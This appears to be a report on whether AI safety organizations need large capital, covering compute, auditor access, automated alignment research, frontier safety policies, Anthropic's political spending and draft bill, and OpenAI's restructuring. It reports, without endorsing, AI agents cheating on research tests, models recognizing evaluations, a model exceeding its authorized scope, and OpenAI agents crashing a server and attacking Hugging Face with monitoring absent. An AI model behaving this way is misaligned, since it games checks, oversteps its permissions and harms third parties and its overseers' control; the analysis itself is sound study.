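In the wider field, hardware seems to have a modest effect on influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that described their hardware, the fifth with the most powerful GPUs accounted for at least 84 percent of total GPU capability each year, but no more than 32 percent of citations. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation ranking only about 3.5 percentage points higher. Hao and colleagues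 likewise found that computing power gives researchers an advantage but doesn't guarantee impact.

These figures are inconclusive for safety research. Citation counts may not reflect a paper's effect on how developers train models or on their products. Only 38.5 percent of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. The figures also leave out the cost of making the models that researchers download, so they are better evidence of what a research team needs than of what the field needs.

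### Whether access matters more than ownership

Most of the work in these studies that outsiders couldn't have done required permission more than money. The studies also give some idea of what an auditor can learn at each level of access.

Sending questions to a model is enough for many tests, including much of METR's work on time horizons, though the answers could mislead an auditor if the model behaves well because it has recognized the test. An auditor who pays for fine-tuning can also learn how a model changes under new training, as Betley and colleagues did. But they switched to an open-weight Qwen model to follow the change every ten training steps.

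Access to the model's internals would let the auditor use the Jacobian lens and perhaps notice that the model represents the evaluation as fake. Access to earlier versions can reveal where a behavior came from. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Only the later version had reactions such as concern for safety in its working memory while it was still reading the user's message.

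At least for the Jacobian lens, access to a model's internals adds little to the computing bill. This supports the view that research on internals is limited mainly by access. Anthropic's researchers could study Sonnet 4.5 because they had its parameters, and a university team with the same parameters could have run much the same analysis.

An auditor could test a model without owning it or taking a copy of its parameters. The developer could run the auditor's program on its own machines and return the results, after checking that they don't leak trade secrets. Developers have good reason to worry about theft of their most valuable parameters, and this way they wouldn't have to hand them over.

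Owners also have advantages that are harder to share. They can study a model months before release, while there is still time to change it, and they don't need to explain in advance what they hope to find. An outsider who has to apply for access to a particular version for a particular purpose will probably miss things that an employee would find by accident.

Research into changing how leading models are trained is the hardest case, because it needs large capital from somebody. It requires both an unfinished model and the compute to train it, perhaps many times. A developer could lend both to outsiders, and OpenAI once pledged part of its compute to alignment research by its own staff. A government could pay for the compute but would still need the developer's model.

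### Whether automated research raises the price

For now, automation seems to lower the cost of some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for the full eight hours allowed to develop an idea. Their AI agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. By then, running five agents had cost about $128, plus computing. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. A team could afford to run these agents even if it couldn't afford to hire another experienced researcher.

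The savings may not extend to harder problems. According to the paper, some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment much longer. A university laboratory with four GPUs could run the training for 150 half-hour attempts in about 19 hours. If each attempt needed all four GPUs for three days, 150 attempts would take 450 days. A company with thousands of GPUs could run them all at once.

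A company that wants ten times as much safety research today has trouble hiring ten times as many good researchers, even at high salaries. If AI agents can do the research, the company can buy more compute instead. Small teams might then produce a shrinking share of the research, even if their own output grew. They could still have an impact, because they don't need to match a company's output to find something it has missed.

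Agents' work also needs checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to cause harm. A developer might then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe.

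Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' 1,601 attempts, even though the agents had clear targets. Usually, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by luck. None of these attempts became a reported result, partly because the tests were fixed in advance and the agents couldn't see the questions.

Small groups already design such tests. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped create the deception and jailbreak tests that Anthropic's agents worked on. Where no good test exists, experts have to judge the research, preferably ones who gain nothing from a favorable verdict. If automation makes experiments cheap, that judgment could become the scarcest part of safety research, and a small independent group can provide it without owning many GPUs.

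### What would settle the question

A handful of studies can show what small teams and large companies can do, but not how often each produces something that matters. A count of influential safety findings would help. It could follow Chen, Bao and colleagues' work on language papers but use a stricter measure of influence than citations, such as whether a developer changed its training or a government adopted a test because of the finding. For each finding, the count would include the type of institution, the compute, the level of access and who provided it.

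Researchers would also need a random sample of safety findings that had no influence. Suppose that 70 percent of influential findings came from frontier developers. That would suggest developers' findings were more likely to be influential if developers produced 30 percent of all safety findings, but not if they produced 80 percent.

If most influential findings needed little compute and no special access, safety research could do without large capital. If the experiments were cheap but depended on the internals of closed models, widening access would be a better remedy than raising more money. The case for safety organizations raising billions to do research would be strongest if the influential experiments were expensive and outsiders couldn't do them even with a developer's cooperation.

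Developers would have to disclose much more than they do now, including which outside findings they used. Even then, a count couldn't fully separate the effect of access from that of talent, because well-funded laboratories attract many of the best researchers. An experiment could separate them better. Several developers could invite proposals from outside teams, give every qualified team the same computing budget, and give a random half of them access to internals and early versions of models. If the half with deeper access produced many more findings that developers used, access would be a large part of what small teams lack. If access made little difference, the experiment could be repeated with equal access and different amounts of compute.

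## Whether a well-funded safety lab changes rivals and governments

Developers can use a research finding no matter who produced it, so the case for a safety-minded company building frontier models rests more on the example it sets for rivals and the attention it gets from governments than on its research. Frontier safety policies are the best place to look for the effect on rivals, because companies publish them and anyone can compare their dates and wording.

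### How frontier safety policies spread

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it hoped other developers would adopt the standard, so that they would compete to solve safety problems.

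OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that all three existed before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many contained each of nine elements.

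| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's parameters | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

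Some of the policy elements that cost developers least were the most widely adopted. Every developer reserved the right to update its policy, which costs nothing, but only eight set conditions for halting development, which could cost a great deal. Amazon and xAI, for instance, set conditions for withholding a release but not for halting development.

Most of the policies cover the same dangers, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many add automated AI research. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Anthropic's policy at the time listed neither among its main threats. The companies therefore seem to have developed a shared idea in their own ways, as Dario Amodei had encouraged in his *prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*.

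A rival can adopt a safety policy that does little to limit it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's policy requires and which it only allows or encourages. It concluded that the policy guarantees no safeguards and lets the chief executive override safety recommendations. It also notes that OpenAI's policy influences other developers, so some later adopters may have followed OpenAI's example more than Anthropic's.

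Companies also don't reliably do what they publicly promise. Eleven of the twelve policies promise to protect models' parameters, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on that protection.

### Other explanations for the spread

Anthropic supports METR's claim to have prototyped the policies. When Anthropic announced its own, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also mentions emerging government proposals as an influence. Without Anthropic's example, other developers could still have followed METR's own proposal, which came out the same month as Anthropic's announcement.

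Governments also asked for safety policies. In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to describe their practices in nine areas of safety. The first area in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembles the name of Anthropic's policy. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published answers on October 27, days before Britain's AI summit. *On the UK Summit*, a blog post from the time, credits the summit with getting the biggest developers, "even Meta", to produce substantive policies.

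Anthropic may have influenced the minister's request. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. Officials may have found it easier to ask for something that a working company had shown it could accept. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals partly through a government, and looking only for direct imitation would miss that influence.

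Policies that companies published later are weaker evidence of imitation. Nine of the twelve appeared after the Seoul summit, and more than half of the twelve appeared in 2025, when legal requirements such as California's SB 53 were also approaching. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also asked to define tiers of risk. Dubach (2026) similarly argues in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies may resemble Anthropic's because all three companies expected regulation.

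When METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the companies that had signed the Seoul promise, six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. For some time, Anthropic's example and their own public promise were not enough to get these companies to publish one.

The dates suggest that Anthropic helped turn METR's idea into normal practice and perhaps sped up its adoption by some months. Anthropic may have had a larger effect on the law. Legislators can more easily require something that leading companies already do, and a developer's support makes it harder for other developers to call a bill unworkable. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was politically risky. But Encode and the other sponsors had already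 brought the bill most of the way to passage, so Anthropic's support may have improved its chances without being decisive.

Amodei doesn't think setting an example is enough. In June 2025 he pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's. But he added that legislation might become necessary because companies could lose their incentive to be transparent as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

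### Whether the lab speeds up the race

A successful safety-minded developer also gives its rivals a stronger competitor to chase. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made this complaint about Anthropic in October 2026, in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He pointed to the company's deals for $500 billion of compute, its team designing custom chips, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

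The history of releases gives this charge only mixed support. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but didn't release it, and OpenAI started the chatbot boom with ChatGPT that November. So OpenAI wasn't responding to a public Anthropic product, although developers can also hurry because they expect a rival to release something. The order of later releases is weak evidence that one prompted another, because a company that launches a model a week after its rival must have started training it months earlier, though it may have moved the launch date.

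Anthropic is more likely to have sped up the field through its fundraising. Dubach reports that the company raised $124 million in its first large round in 2021, and that investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026, when it raised another $30 billion. Investors could see from this that a company founded by researchers who had left a leading developer might become extremely valuable. Newer research companies such as Safe Superintelligence may have benefited. But OpenAI had turned to investors two years before Anthropic existed, and its success would have attracted money to the field anyway.

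About fourteen OpenAI researchers followed Amodei out of the company, according to Dubach. Their departure could have slowed the race, because OpenAI would have found them hard to replace, but it could also have sped it up, because OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to argue for caution and the field gained a second company able to train leading models.

After dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach treats the refusal as a sign of sincerity because Amodei gave up a lot by refusing. One could also see it as a missed chance to reduce the number of companies in the race, though the offer might not have lasted, since Altman was back within days.

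Amodei replied to Calvin that compute deals and spending on AI research are ordinary business for a company with Anthropic's strategy. He says he has repeatedly learned that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He also assumes that without Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek would have kept racing. DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors so much in January 2025 that Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day.

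The race might still have been slower without Anthropic, however. One more competitor matters less in a crowded field, unless it leads. If a follower drops out, the leaders still have much the same reasons to hurry, but everyone else has to respond to the company in front. Anthropic's reply was therefore more convincing when its models trailed OpenAI's than it is now. Its lead is supposed to give its safety practices more influence, but it also pushes rivals to match its pace.

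Dubach proposes comparing how quickly capabilities spread with how quickly rivals adopt safety practices. On the evidence up to May 2026, he thinks capabilities were spreading faster. The available figures fit his view. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, while more than half of the twelve safety policies appeared over a year after Anthropic's. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, since a lab can simply decide to publish a policy but needs technical progress to catch up on capability. Anthropic's impact also depends on whether safety practices spread faster than they would have without it, which might be true even if they spread more slowly than capabilities.

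### Campaign money

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, because "vast resources" were flowing to groups that opposed them. The main such group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, more than six times Anthropic's gift.

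Other donors narrowed the gap. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) shows that Anthropic had given only a quarter of what the group raised by the end of June. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026), though a restricted gift can free other donors' money for candidates. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a linked super PAC, and that several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

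NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for the November 2026 elections.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were running in safe seats. The two groups competed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She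 lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

The winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. It is hard to say how much Public First's money contributed. Democrats did well across the country, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group did better with Democratic candidates than with Republicans. Both networks had also largely withdrawn from general-election races by November. Public opinion may have mattered more than either group's advertising, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

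Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the candidate's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a group needs fewer allies to block legislation than to pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

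The clearest effect on a rival came from OpenAI's own employees, who objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Anthropic may have helped indirectly, because an unhappy OpenAI researcher could threaten to join a competitor that funded the other side.

Campaigning doesn't require as much capital as a frontier developer has. Anthropic's two gifts together were less than it spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the first half of 2026, and other donors had given Public First Action $60 million by the end of June. But Anthropic could afford its gifts without much strain, and its success has made some of its employees rich enough to give large sums themselves.

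### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic had for some time opposed *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company angered White House officials by lobbying against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate later rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic said one aim of its first gift to Public First Action was to oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

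In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, and no other agency could halt one on its own. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

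Calvin objected that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reports his view that it would stop states from suspending a dangerous model and then make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. Bores cited Anthropic's June statement that Congress shouldn't preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's proposed framework. He thought the draft was weaker than that framework and, in places, than state laws.

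Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. He preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, but found it weaker on making new rules and on emergency shutdowns. He also noted that Anthropic's draft didn't require auditors to hold a government license, and warned that without licensing they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

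Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that some members of Congress won't pass a law that leaves every state rule in place. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as promising to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought the changes addressed details but not the main problem.

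Anthropic had reason to fear federal power, since the government had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might limit shutdown powers out of distrust of the executive branch. That distrust could justify requiring a judge's order but not removing the states' powers, because a person who distrusts the federal government should want someone else to be able to act. Cimino's political explanation and the critics' suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its business both fit that part of the bill better.

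The draft has not led to any law so far, but the episode suggests that a company's influence in Congress doesn't necessarily improve safety. If lawmakers assume that the most safety-minded developer's proposal is the strictest the industry could accept, a weak proposal from Anthropic could do more harm than the same text from a company without that reputation.

### A seat at the table

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Altman agreed within days, according to the news agency ANI, and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company. No law required OpenAI to do this, so it is better evidence of a race to the top than most of the safety policies. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and promising more scrutiny was also in its interest.

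The call did less to change government policy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". A month later, Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether its ideas on pacing could become legislation, and the draft bill didn't include them.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is a voluntary public promise, so it is not legally binding.

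Anthropic would hardly have been included without its size. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI were included too, so a reputation for safety wasn't what earned an invitation. Anthropic's presence can't be credited with mission impact without knowing whether the company got something into the accord that the other five would have left out.

### What would settle the point

The best evidence of a race to the top would be a rival copying a safety practice that costs it money, before any government asks for it and without demand from customers. One candidate is Anthropic's strict filters against biological misuse, which Amodei lists among the company's sacrifices and describes as commercially costly. If rivals adopted equally strict filters and lost legitimate biology customers as a result, the pursuit of sales wouldn't explain the decision. Fear of lawsuits might, so researchers would also need dated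 internal documents showing that Anthropic's example, or the loss of recruits to Anthropic, had prompted it.

Anthropic loosened commitments when it rewrote its policy in 2026, which offers a test of whether rivals also follow it toward weaker rules. If they loosen the same commitments soon afterward and cite Anthropic, that would show that they follow its lead, though with a bad result for safety. If they keep stricter rules than Anthropic's, they probably had their own reasons for those rules from the start.

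Testing the charge that Anthropic speeds up its rivals requires similar records. A rival's release schedule might show that managers cut testing short because Anthropic was about to launch a model. The suspension of Anthropic's best models from June 12 to July 1, 2026, was too brief to change what other companies trained, but it could have changed when they released models. If those companies postponed releases during the suspension, Anthropic's products had been part of why they were hurrying.

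## OpenAI: a nonprofit's mission and its need for capital, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI tried to fund itself with donations before it turned to investors, so its history provides evidence on whether a safety organization needs large capital and whether such capital weakens safety work. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

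### Donations, and a donor who wanted control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They feared that Google, which owned the leading AI company DeepMind, would build AGI first and answer to its shareholders. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter about OpenAI's structure, quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. Anthropic later gave much the same reason for building its own models.

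The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) write in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the founding group pledged $1 billion. In *Why OpenAI’s structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) reported $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. Together, the cash and credits came to about a quarter of the pledge.

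The shortfall doesn't prove that donors would have refused to give more. In its early days, OpenAI thought progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers, so it may not have needed the full billion at first. When it changed its mind about computing power, it looked for more donations, but Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit".

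In March 2017, Altman still said publicly that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. About a year later, the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit company. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that in early 2018 Musk proposed to take charge of OpenAI, either by owning most of a new for-profit arm or by having his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year.

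Musk stopped giving to OpenAI after donating $38 million, more than a quarter of all the cash it received in donations. According to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman later testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and put the organization in a very difficult place. Musk says he was responding to deceptive conduct. Whoever is right, OpenAI was vulnerable to a funder before it had any investors. An organization that relies on a few large donors can face the same pressure as one that sells shares, and it may have fewer other sources of money if it resists.

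### How the profit cap worked

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, about forty times everything donors had given it in cash and credits. It set up the capped-profit company to raise that money.

The first investors put in just over $100 million and could earn up to 100 times their stake, or about $10 billion in total. If their stakes earned $15 billion, they would keep $10 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $5 billion. Investors therefore gave up nothing unless OpenAI did extraordinarily well, which Altman thought it might. He said in May 2019 that a company that built AGI could perhaps capture "all future value in the universe", and that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have that.

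Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion over time, over fifty times what donors had supplied. The Decoder reports that Microsoft had a claim to roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits.

The need for investors' money turned OpenAI from a research organization into a business within about a year. By its own account, it had to show by 2020 that its technology could earn revenue before reaching AGI, because otherwise it couldn't raise more capital, "so we built our first product". OpenAI adds that the product taught it how different safety in the real world is from safety in the laboratory, so its safety work may have gained something from the change.

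### The argument for ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI argued that it had outgrown this structure. It said the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI showed what it would take to continue its mission. Investors wanted to back OpenAI, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares in a company with a familiar structure. OpenAI planned to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

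The argument combined removing the cap on investors' returns with ending the nonprofit's control, two changes that investors might want for different reasons. An uncapped share is worth more than a capped one, but investors would gain from ending the nonprofit's control only if they expected the nonprofit to refuse something profitable. OpenAI came close to saying so when it complained that the old structure didn't let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", a limit it had presented as a strength in 2019.

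The open letter also quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on contractual conditions. If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, some could withhold money they had promised or take back their investment with interest. These conditions are unusually direct evidence of resource dependence, because they tied funding to a change in the rules that were supposed to protect the mission.

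### The open letter and OpenAI's answer

In April 2025, the letter's signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Both had authority because OpenAI was headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law.

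Their legal argument started from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only a means to that end, as Brockman had said in 2019. The signatories cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case which held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. They argued that control over a leading AI developer was the nonprofit's best means of advancing its purpose, so giving up that control would threaten the purpose and exceed the directors' legal powers.

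They argued that a fair price wouldn't solve the problem, because no sum could buy the nonprofit the same influence over AGI again. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also warned that the public would lose its main protection, an attorney general's power to take a charity's directors to court for neglecting its purpose. Only shareholders could sue over how a public benefit corporation balanced profit and mission.

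OpenAI's answer was mostly about competition. It said in the court filing that every significant competitor had a familiar structure and could offer ordinary shares, which attracted investors and skilled staff. The signatories replied that OpenAI's purpose was not to win market share. They accepted that competitiveness might help the mission indirectly, but thought OpenAI first had to show why humanity would be better off if it, rather than a rival, built AGI. They doubted it could show this after abandoning what most distinguished it from its rivals. They also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained why a simpler capital structure required ending nonprofit control.

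That last objection proved the strongest. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI’s structure* that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI kept its investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports that, according to Altman, the Japanese investor SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Altman says the compromise is good enough for investors that "they're happy to continue to fund us".

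So OpenAI could raise capital on this scale without ending nonprofit control, though investors might have insisted on ending it if they had expected the nonprofit to use its power often. OpenAI did remove the cap on investors' returns. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not with many good AGI companies. If he was right about competition, few investors would have earned enough to reach the cap, and removing it should have been worth little to them. Their demands for a simpler structure suggest that they expected it to be worth more.

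### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

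The attorneys general secured 20 concessions in return for not objecting. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain, the group behind the letter, compares the outcome with the two earlier arrangements.

| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
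| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| Who gets profits above the old cap? | The nonprofit | Shareholders | Shareholders, including the foundation |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Must OpenAI stop competing with a safer project close to AGI? | Yes, under its charter | Not mentioned | Yes, under its charter |

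The most important condition requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Another, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Executives must also meet with the attorneys general's staff at least once a quarter.

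The foundation's other powers are weaker than they look. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them, but seven of its own eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at the start, so to replace that board they would have to dismiss themselves. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. The foundation holds 26 percent of the shares, so if it opposed them, they would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. This makes removal a small threat unless the foundation's stake shrinks. The critics also worry that the promise of extra shares gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution.

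Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first.

### Altman's dismissal and the compute pledge

The nonprofit's board used its greatest power, with little success, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said it had lost confidence in his candor. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees objected, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

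Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable. Events fit resource dependence theory. The board had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but OpenAI couldn't operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Later directors know this and may hesitate to use the same power.

The episode is weaker evidence that money eroded safety, though. The board complained about Altman's honesty but didn't accuse him of any particular unsafe decision. Employees may have supported him partly because they owned a share of the company, but also because he was popular or because the board had explained itself badly. A purely donor-funded nonprofit could also lose its staff if it dismissed a popular leader, although it wouldn't have an investor like Microsoft to contend with.

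A broken promise about computing power would be more direct evidence. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after the team's leaders left. The signatories of the open letter, several of whom worked at OpenAI during that period, say OpenAI broke this promise.

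They were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring at the time, and only records of how much compute the team received could confirm their claim. If they are right, the case seriously challenges the view that capital helps safety, because OpenAI had raised money partly to buy compute and would have failed to give the safety team the share it had promised. The pledge was ambitious by industry standards. Anthropic's figure for its sample week in 2026 was 6 percent, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

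### Delays, pauses and a shelved model

The best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards can work comes from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Not for Private Gain (2026), the critics' September update on the restructuring, quotes his testimony from that May. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance.

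When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has, but he didn't say which models were delayed, for how long or at what cost. A week's delay to a minor model would be much weaker evidence of the nonprofit's control than a month's delay to a flagship.

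In August 2026 OpenAI paused more expensive work, some of its training and testing, as its Astra model approached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls critical. On August 18 it announced new safeguards and said it would slow its training while it put them in place. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope. That decision had a cost because OpenAI had already trained the model, but it could still sell a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Sol.

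These decisions look less impressive beside OpenAI's conduct a few weeks earlier. According to the critics' update, staff linked suspicious behavior by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on June 27, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7, with no automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible.

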